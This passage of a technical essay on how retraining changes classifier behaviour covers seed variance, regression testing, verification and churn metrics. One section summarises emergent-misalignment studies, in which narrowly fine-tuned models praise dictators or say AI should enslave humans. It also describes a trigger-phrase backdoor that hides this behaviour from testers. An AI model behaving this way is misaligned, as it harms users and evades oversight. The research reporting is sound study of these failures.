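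On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The worst version relied on the shortcut completely, which could not be seen from its ordinary test score.

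Later work suggests that the 100 models had learned distinct strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that researchers who re-examined them found that those relying on word overlap and those using syntax lay in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, this means that moving from a model in one group to one in the other requires passing through weights that perform worse than either.

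D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a larger BERT, pretraining it with five different seeds and fine-tuning each resulting model 20 times. Accuracy on ordinary sentences again stayed within about one percentage point, while results on many stress tests varied much more. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other even after fine-tuning. An organisation that fine-tunes a new release of a pretrained model on its old data may therefore inherit changes that it cannot detect with its own data.

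Part of any such spread is noise, because a finite test set will favour some runs by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to remove that part. If a network's mistakes on different images are independent of each other, luck alone produces a predictable variance, and whatever exceeds it reflects real differences between networks:

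$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Var}(\text{error on image } i)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and the variances are taken across training runs. Jordan applied this to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on a second set collected to resemble it. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, it was 0.257, more than seven times as large as on the ordinary set. So the extra spread on unfamiliar inputs is real, although accuracy on drawings still differs only modestly between most pairs of networks.

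Jordan's results are also evidence against retraining several times and keeping the version with the best test score. Among thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the quarter that scored highest on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

### Whether two trainings draw the same boundary

Stress tests count right and wrong answers. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the decision boundaries directly. They picked three training images at random and took the flat plane that passes through them, most of whose points are blends of the three. Two networks classified 2,500 points on the plane. The reproducibility score is the share of points to which both gave the same class, averaged over 500 such planes:

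$$R(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{\#\{x \in S : f(x;\theta_1) = f(x;\theta_2)\}}{|S|}\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of points on one plane and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two networks. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, the score was 83.7%. A different optimiser raised it to 87.2%. For a small vision transformer it was about 75%.

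Somepalli and colleagues conclude that networks largely do learn the same model twice, and the decision boundaries they plot look alike. Their results are less reassuring for someone replacing an existing classifier. ResNet-18 was right on 95.3% of test images, so two such networks can disagree on at most 9.4% of them, since they agree whenever both are right. They disagreed on 16.3% of the points between training images. This suggests that agreement starts to weaken quite close to the data, although nobody needs to classify the points themselves, which are blends of images such as a frog and an aeroplane.

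When 20% of the training labels were wrong, very narrow and very wide networks had reproducible decision boundaries, but networks just large enough to fit most of the training data did not. The boundaries of these mid-sized networks broke into many small fragments, which fell in different places on each run. The pattern was similar when Somepalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and varied the sample of training data, which is closer to nightly retraining.

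The fragments disappear far from the data. Given images of random pixels, each network assigned almost all of them to one or two classes. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs drift towards a constant. The favoured class depended on the architecture. One convolutional network classified all such images as birds, while the vision transformer classified them as frogs or cars. A candidate with a new architecture might therefore reclassify a whole region of distant inputs.

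### Whether larger pretrained models narrow the spread

All of that evidence dates from 2023 or earlier. Early results were mixed on whether larger models with broader pretraining change less when retrained. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more than twice as much on images with changed contrast. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the larger one was far less stable, with a real standard deviation of 2.08 points against 0.21 for the smaller.

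More recent work on language models offers a reason why size could push in both directions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance on some tasks splits into two groups across seeds, so that a model either acquires a skill or does not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and linked these sudden gains to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to. The chance of success rises with size. If a fraction $p$ of seeds succeed, the standard deviation between them is proportional to

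$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is largest when half succeed. Growing the model would then widen the spread on a given skill at first and narrow it later, and at any size there may be some skills near the halfway point.

Those models are small, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), also varied greatly between random seeds, even when the models all saw the data in the same order. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that greater capacity made individual predictions more stable when it also improved accuracy, but otherwise had little overall effect.

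The closest recent parallel to a routine update comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with a 2-billion-parameter language component to 460 hours of audiobooks, using six random seeds and the same starting weights. The share of words the model got wrong varied between runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The seed that gave the fewest errors on audiobooks gave the most on Common Voice.

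With an 8-billion-parameter version, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The larger model may have been steadier, but Ginjala and colleagues ran it with only three seeds, and the range of three results is normally about two-thirds that of six. More varied training data seemed to help. With 960 hours of training data that included harder recordings, the seed had much less influence on most measures of how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the seed's influence, so the amount of data alone does not explain the improvement.

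In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small transformer 278 times on facts about the relative positions of cities, then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between them. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from elsewhere. The median model was right on 89% of new examples of the same kind. On groups that mixed the two sets of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models, although their final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss did not reliably select those that did well on mixed groups.

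The difference between the models came from the internal map of the world that each had formed. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates during training, accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Copying its internal representation raised accuracy to about 28%. Copying only its outputs left accuracy at the original level, even though the models' outputs on pretraining text became more alike. Two versions of a model can therefore agree closely on familiar inputs and still differ in whatever determines their answers on unfamiliar ones.

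Much larger models might behave more consistently. The largest model in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters, and pretraining a much larger one dozens of times would be very expensive.

### Narrow fine-tuning that changes unrelated answers

New data on one task can also change answers on seemingly unrelated tasks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared the harmfulness of language models' answers before and after fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case tested, including when the data was Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. The increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, five runs with a small Llama model produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, though some of that range may come from randomness in how the models choose words.

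*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The examples included nothing about ethics, politics or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by praising dictators or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

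The controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code for the same kind of request did not show this effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a security class did not show it on the main questions either. Their training code was just as insecure as in the main experiment, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It then gave misaligned answers only when the question contained that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

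*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of responses were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that became more active after such fine-tuning. Artificially increasing the feature's activity made a normal model misaligned, suggesting a possible mechanism. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

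In a later post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general, a solution that fitted the data with smaller changes to the weights. This is another example of underspecification, because "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful" both fit the new examples, and the training procedure leads to one of them for reasons that its users did not choose.

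### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

There is also evidence that ordinary accuracy is a good guide to performance on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy were usually more accurate on shifted data, often in a nearly linear relationship. This relationship held for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from a different hospital. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models trained on more data tend to improve on both ordinary and stress tests.

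The comparisons that link ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted inputs include weak and strong models of many designs. An incumbent and a candidate usually come from the same pipeline and differ by a fraction of a percentage point. D'Amour and colleagues found that the relationship mostly disappears among models that close together, so a team can't rely on ordinary accuracy to infer how an update will behave on shifted inputs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that ordinary and shifted tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that there is no relationship.

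| Models from one pipeline | Shifted test | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT classifiers | Spelling errors | 0.40 |
| 100 BERT classifiers | Sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.07 |
| 50 ResNet-50 networks | ObjectNet | 0.22 |
| 30 BiT networks | ObjectNet | 0.47 |
| 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure | A different population | 0.14 |

For the corrupted photographs, the data were compatible with no correlation. Spelling errors leave the task largely unchanged, which may be why ordinary accuracy remains somewhat informative there. The word-overlap sentences are designed to distinguish models that use a shortcut from models that use the right rule, even though both can do equally well on ordinary text. Teney and colleagues note more generally that ordinary accuracy cannot identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions about the task.

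A training method that improves average accuracy can still produce a worse model, because accuracy varies between runs. Suppose a new method raises ResNet-50's expected accuracy on pixelated images by one point. Individual runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the retrained model will still do worse than the current one on pixelated images about 38% of the time.

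The average can also stay stable while many answers change, as in the RoBERTa runs on yes-or-no questions. The 50 ResNets had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must have been between two wrong answers. In a spam filter with only two classes, one version would be right and the other wrong in every disagreement.

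Changing only the random seed when retraining a medical model can change which patients it flags when their records are unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, so a model that relied on physiology should have changed few of its warnings. Two versions that differed only in their seed both changed many of their warnings, one far more than the other, and most of the changes in one version were for different patients or times than those in the other.

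## Why regression tests for rule-based systems are not enough

Programmers can check an edited program with little effort by rerunning the tests that the old version passed, known as regression tests, and adding a few new ones for the edit. There is a good argument for this practice when the program is made of explicit rules, but each step of that argument either fails or becomes much weaker for a retrained classifier.

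### The argument for rules

Suppose a mail server has three hand-written rules instead of a trained filter, and applies them in order until one matches. The supplier rule delivers any message from a listed supplier. The attachment rule quarantines any message with a program attached. The invoice rule quarantines any message that contains "invoice" and links to an unfamiliar domain. The server delivers everything else. The administrator then edits the invoice rule so that it applies only to messages from first-time senders.

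The case for testing this edit lightly has four premises:

1. A specification gives the right output for every input.
2. The edit touches rules that the administrator can identify.
3. Inputs that do not reach those rules keep their old outputs.
4. A manageable number of tests can cover every branch, meaning every way a rule can turn out.

If all four are true, the old tests plus a few around the edit are enough. The third premise also puts a ceiling on churn. If $A$ is the set of inputs that reach the edited rule, then

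$$\text{churn} = P\big(f_{\text{new}}(x) \neq f_{\text{old}}(x)\big) \le P(x \in A)$$

In this example, the edit affects only messages that get past the first two rules, contain both the word and the link, and come from a known sender. If those messages make up 0.3% of the mail, the administrator knows before running any tests that churn will be 0.3%.

Aviation has turned this reasoning into formal procedure. DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for software on board civil aircraft. Developers who modify approved software carry out a change impact analysis. They trace the change from the requirement through the code to the tests, look for other components that share its data or depend on its timing, and list everything they must recheck.

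The standard also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. At the lowest of three levels, the tests must run every statement. At the next, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which is roughly what programmers call branch coverage. At the highest, where a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The edited invoice rule has three conditions, so four messages are enough for MC/DC: one that meets all three, and three that each fail a different one.

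Full coverage does not prove that rules are correct. If the specification requires quarantining attachments above 10 MB but the code uses a 100 MB limit, tests with 1 MB and 200 MB attachments cover both branches and pass. Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

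### Labelled examples in place of a specification

A test oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input. For the three rules, the specification is the oracle. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, argues that traditional testing assumes deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning systems violate both assumptions. For most classifiers, the lack of an oracle is the more serious problem, because a trained model usually gives the same output for the same input.

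A spam filter has labelled messages instead. Each label gives the right answer only for its own message, and sometimes not even for that one, because two users may label the same newsletter differently. A message very different from the labelled ones may have no label, and the person asked to label it may not know which label is right.

A failed test also means something different for a classifier. If an edited rule fails an old test, either the code is wrong or somebody has changed the requirements. A classifier with 99% accuracy should fail about one test in a hundred, and a candidate can fail some that the incumbent passed without being any worse overall. The five RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed each failed about 3% of the questions that another passed. If a team picked 100 questions at random from those that one model passed and required every candidate to pass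 them all, it would reject about 96% of equally good candidates. Teams therefore have to judge most tests statistically, with a stated tolerance for failures.

Some trained classifiers do have a complete specification. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones that recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports that no turn is needed. It looks up its advice in five certified tables, each covering nearly 90 million situations. The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them. For these networks, the tables give the right answer at every point on a fine grid.

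*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the tables called for no turn, but only 57% to 70% of the time where a turn was necessary. These figures count any different advice as a mismatch, so a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts the same as a turn the wrong way. Even so, agreement was lowest where errors matter most, and an average dominated by uneventful situations would have hidden this. Using the tables as an oracle reveals such errors but does not prevent training from producing them.

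### When every weight can change

The second and third premises depend on an edit being confined to an identifiable part of the system. When an administrator retrains a filter, the program code may not change, but almost all the weights do. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, similarly note that most edits to a large program affect a small part of it, whereas most updates to a network alter weights in one or many layers.

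Sculley, Holt, Golovin and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called this the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). If the values of one input feature change, training may give different weights to all the others. They also apply the principle to training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment. A change impact analysis of a retrained network would therefore usually list every input, giving an upper bound on churn of 100%.

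Taken literally, the slogan is an overstatement, because most answers usually stay the same after retraining. The RoBERTa models agreed on most questions, and adding an example to a nearest-neighbour classifier changes its predictions only near that example. But the team can no longer tell in advance which answers will stay the same.

Change impact analysis is still useful for some classifier updates. If an update only moves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, the decision changes only for messages with scores from 0.6 up to 0.7, so a team can apply the analysis just as it would to a rule.

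Linear classifiers also allow a partial version of this. Suppose that retraining a filter with three features lowers the weight of "invoice" from 0.9 to 0.3, raises that of an unfamiliar link from 1.6 to 1.7, moves that of a known sender from −1.2 to −1.1, and leaves the constant unchanged. No message's log-odds can then fall by more than 0.6 or rise by more than 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, every message that the incumbent scored above 0.74 is still classified as spam, and every message it scored below 0.55 is still classified as legitimate. Only the messages in between need checking. With three features the administrator could list all eight possible messages instead, but the same calculation works for any number of features. In a filter with 100,000 features, though, many small changes can add up to a range so wide that almost every message still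 needs checking.

### Neuron coverage

Measuring which lines of code the tests run is nearly useless for a neural network, because the program performs the same multiplications for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting units instead. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with hidden units $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\#\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}}{\#N}$$

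where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of unit $n$ and $t$ is a chosen cut-off. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. Later researchers made it stricter. One version divides each unit's normal range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates an adaptation of MC/DC.

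The evidence that high coverage means thorough testing is weak. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, and reports finding faulty behaviour in unusual cases beyond that point. In *DeepXplore*'s measurements, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the units in three networks. Much of this difference may come from the cut-off that the tester chose for counting a unit as covered. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks tested with higher coverage are not reliably harder to fool.

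Branch coverage works for rules because everything that takes the same path through the mail server gets the same decision. One test therefore reveals the decision for the whole path. A ReLU network has something similar to a path, namely the set of units that are active for a given input. But there are far too many such sets to test. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 units in each hidden layer, so the first layer alone can divide the space of inputs into as many as

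$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, and five more layers subdivide them. The decision boundary can also run through the middle of a region, so two inputs that activate exactly the same units can still get different decisions.

Neuron coverage has a more basic flaw as a way to compare versions. Reversing the sign of every weight and constant in the final layer of a two-class network reverses every decision, but the hidden units respond exactly as before, so coverage does not change. Neuron coverage may still help a tester generate varied inputs. *DeepXplore* used it that way while searching for inputs on which several networks disagreed, and relied on the disagreement, not coverage, to expose possible errors.

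### Tangled rules and fixed functions

Real rule-based systems are often less tidy than the mail server. XCON, a 1980s expert system that configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, grew to thousands of rules and became increasingly hard to change. Rules interact most when they share stored information. Suppose the server adds the sender of every message it delivers to a list of known senders. An edit to the attachment rule then changes who gets onto the list, which changes what the invoice rule does a week later. The third premise is false for those later messages, even though nobody edited the invoice rule.

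When several rules in a rule-based system depend on the same list, the administrator can find them by searching the code for every rule that reads it. In a neural network, every weight in a layer may contribute to the same output, so a similar search returns the whole network. The difference is partly one of degree, since a neglected system of 5,000 overlapping rules may be harder to update safely than a logistic regression with 50 weights, which a person can compare one by one.

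A trained classifier is a fixed function, just as a compiled set of rules is, so its regression tests are repeatable, and some are worth enforcing strictly. For example, a company might keep 50 messages from its largest supplier and reject any candidate filter that quarantines one. But a retrained filter that delivers all 50 may still quarantine the supplier's next message, because that message may contain a word that isn't in the 50 and whose weight has just changed. The supplier rule doesn't have this problem, since if it delivers one message from a listed supplier, it delivers them all.

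A team can avoid this by keeping its most important guarantees outside the trained model. If the supplier rule runs before the filter, retraining cannot make the filter quarantine that supplier's mail. Boniol and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, called a safety net, for ACAS Xu, in which the system falls back on parts of the original tables where a network is unreliable. Storing those parts uses up some of the memory that the network saved. Their own solution stores the tables as binary decision diagrams, a compact form that gives exactly the same advice at every grid point.

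### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification of a neural network offers something that no set of tests can. It proves that a property holds for every input in a region $X$, even if there are infinitely many:

$$\text{for all } x \in X,\quad f(x) \text{ satisfies } \psi$$

Here $\psi$ is a condition on the output. For ACAS Xu, one such condition is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a given range of distances and speeds. For an image classifier, $X$ is often the set of all images in which each pixel differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount, and $\psi$ is the condition that the class stays the same.

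Most leading verifiers calculate bounds on the output and split the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and this output:

$$y = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ is always positive. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so treating the units separately gives $y \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, which does not prove the property. The verifier then considers $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$ separately. In each case one unit is zero, so $y \ge 0.5$, which proves the property. In the worst case, this method needs a separate calculation for every combination of active and inactive units. With 300 units, as in an ACAS Xu network, that would be $2^{300}$ calculations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good verifiers need far fewer because they choose their splits well.

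An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and others never finished. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on six of the benchmarks.

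| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Detects malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Classifies photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies photographs (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
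| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The small transformers were harder than VGG-16, a network about 2,000 times as large, partly because of their architecture and partly because the benchmark's designers removed the easy queries. Some VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel vary. VGG-16 was also the largest network a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

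Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner made one such error, and another leading tool made 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made none. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than the winner, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results, so a proof very close to the boundary may not hold for the deployed network.

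More importantly, a proof covers only the property and region someone specified. Ladner and colleagues' 139 proofs concern one family of networks, and Boniol and colleagues found that the same family gave different advice from the tables in at least 30% of the situations that required a turn. The two results do not conflict, because the ten properties behind the queries describe only selected situations.

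For text, even describing the region is difficult. The sentence benchmark was built by rewriting each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, converting every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box around the results. The verifier then checked every point in the box. A counterexample is a point that the network misclassifies, but it may not correspond to any sentence. The box may also leave out other sentences with the same meaning.

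### Whether a proof survives retraining

A proof about the incumbent is not a proof about the candidate. Suppose retraining changes the small network above to

$$y = 1.5 - 1.2\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The property still holds, but the verifier has to recalculate the bounds, which are now 0.3 for $x \ge 0$ and 0.5 for $x < 0$. If the new weight were 1.6 instead of 1.2, $y$ would be −0.1 at $x = 1$ and the property would be false. The verifier can still reuse the way the old proof divided up the problem, because the split at zero was useful for the incumbent and is probably useful for the candidate.

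Ugare and colleagues built a tool, IVAN, on this idea. It starts the new proof from only the splits that helped in the old one. They tested it on networks they had compressed by rounding the weights. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

IVAN's speedup shrinks as the weights change more. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on five image classifiers. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower on four of the five because the old splits had become a poor guide. They point out that even the 2% test alters a network more than compression or fine-tuning usually does, so a light update may keep most of the speedup. Training from a new random seed probably would not, because unit 7 in the new network may have a different function from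 unit 7 in the old one. IVAN also requires both versions to have the same architecture.

Other attempts at reuse have had modest results even without retraining. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that carries information between related queries about a single network and runs up to 1.9 times as fast. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a method that saves intermediate results as templates. They found that its usefulness varied widely with the training method and the type of query, and in some cases it was very unlikely to save any time.

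A more direct way to check an update is to prove something about both versions at once. In the two-feature spam filter with the tilted boundary, the candidate's log-odds exceeded the incumbent's by $0.4x_1$. Since $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 in the square containing the training data, the log-odds of a message in that square cannot change by more than 0.4. This proves the bound for infinitely many messages, but not for those outside the square, such as the one at $(50, -2)$, where the log-odds change by 20.

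Neural networks need a verifier for this kind of comparison. Ugare and colleagues mention ReluDiff, a 2020 tool that bounds the difference between two networks' outputs over a region. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing such queries, assumed a single network, so users had to merge several into one file before they could compare them. The new version accepts several networks in one query. A team still has to decide where the old and new versions of its network should agree, because an update is meant to change some of the network's behaviour.

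Each established practice for rules has a counterpart for trained classifiers, though usually a weaker one. One in the table is the metamorphic test, which checks how the output responds to a known change in the input. Another is measuring accuracy separately on slices, which are subgroups of inputs defined in advance.

| Practice for rules | Replacement for a trained classifier | What the replacement cannot show |
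|---|---|---|
| Specification as the oracle | Labelled test data | The right answer for inputs without labels |
| Expected output worked out for each test | Metamorphic tests | Whether the original output was right |
| Change impact analysis | Running incumbent and candidate on the same inputs | Changes on inputs that nobody ran |
| Rerunning all the old tests | A short list of inputs that must never change | That similar inputs keep their outputs |
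| Requiring every test to pass | Statistical acceptance with a stated tolerance | That any particular input is safe |
| Branch coverage | Separate results for each slice | Failures in subgroups that nobody defined |
| Proof that the code meets its specification | Formal verification of the network | Anything outside the stated region and property, or about the next version |

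## Measuring and reducing changed predictions

When a team runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same $n$ inputs, the simplest thing to measure is churn:

$$\text{churn} = \frac{\#\{i : f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\}}{n}$$

Here $f_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x_i)$ are the two versions' decisions on input $i$. The administrator of a spam filter can measure churn on a month of unlabelled mail, and needs labels only to find out whether the changes are improvements.

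### Negative and positive flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as an input that the incumbent classified correctly and the candidate gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. With $y_i$ as the right answer, the rates are

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\#\{i : f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i,\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}}{n}, \qquad \text{PFR} = \frac{\#\{i : f_{\text{old}}(x_i) \neq y_i,\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i) = y_i\}}{n}$$

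Let $B$ be the share of inputs that both versions get wrong. The candidate's error rate is $B + \text{NFR}$ and the incumbent's is $B + \text{PFR}$, so

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{old}} = \text{NFR} - \text{PFR}$$

A small gain in accuracy can therefore come from a few positive flips or from many flips that nearly cancel out. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes a malware classifier that the security company FireEye retrained. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the candidate misclassified 246 files that the incumbent had got right, 0.12% of the test set. By the formula, positive flips must have been about 0.35%, so retraining fixed roughly three mistakes for every new one.

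With two classes, every changed prediction goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so churn equals NFR plus PFR. With more classes, the two versions can also make different wrong predictions for the same input, which adds to churn but not to either flip rate.

Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, give an example in which the incumbent is 90% accurate and the candidate 91%. In the best case, the candidate keeps every correct answer and fixes some errors, and churn is 1%. In the worst case, the two versions never fail on the same input, so the candidate gets 9% of inputs newly wrong and 10% newly right, and churn is 19%. Churn can't be higher because two versions can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, state the general bound that churn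 is at most the sum of the two error rates.

Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, while Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, divide by the inputs the old model got right. *RAGFlip* examines the replacement of BM25, an older keyword search method, with neural search systems. On 3,452 questions, BM25 placed a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600, and the replacement E5 did so for 2,959. E5 failed on 63 of BM25's 1,600 successes, which is a negative flip rate of 3.9% by Irankhah and Arif's definition and 1.8% by Yan and colleagues'. When only the first result counted, the three replacements tested lost 29% to 38% of BM25's successes on these questions, though all three still performed much better than BM25 overall.

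### Why churn makes an improvement harder to establish

Give each test input a value of 1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gain in accuracy. If the inputs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{PFR} + \text{NFR} - (\text{PFR} - \text{NFR})^2}{n}}$$

In Cormier and colleagues' example, the gain is one percentage point. With 10,000 test inputs, the standard error of that gain is 0.10 points if churn is 1% and 0.44 points if churn is 19%. At 19% churn, a team would need about 19 times as many labelled inputs to measure the gain as precisely as at 1%.

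Labelling only the inputs on which the versions disagree saves work, but the number of labels needed still varies widely. Cormier and colleagues calculate that 10 are enough in the best case and almost 1,000 are necessary in the worst. Even 1,000 may be too few, because the candidate would need 527 wins to reach the usual 5% significance level and would average 526, so its chance of passing would be about even.

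### How much churn new training data causes

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured churn on nine chemistry datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network ten times on different bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original training set, but its examples are drawn at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Depending on the dataset, two of these networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

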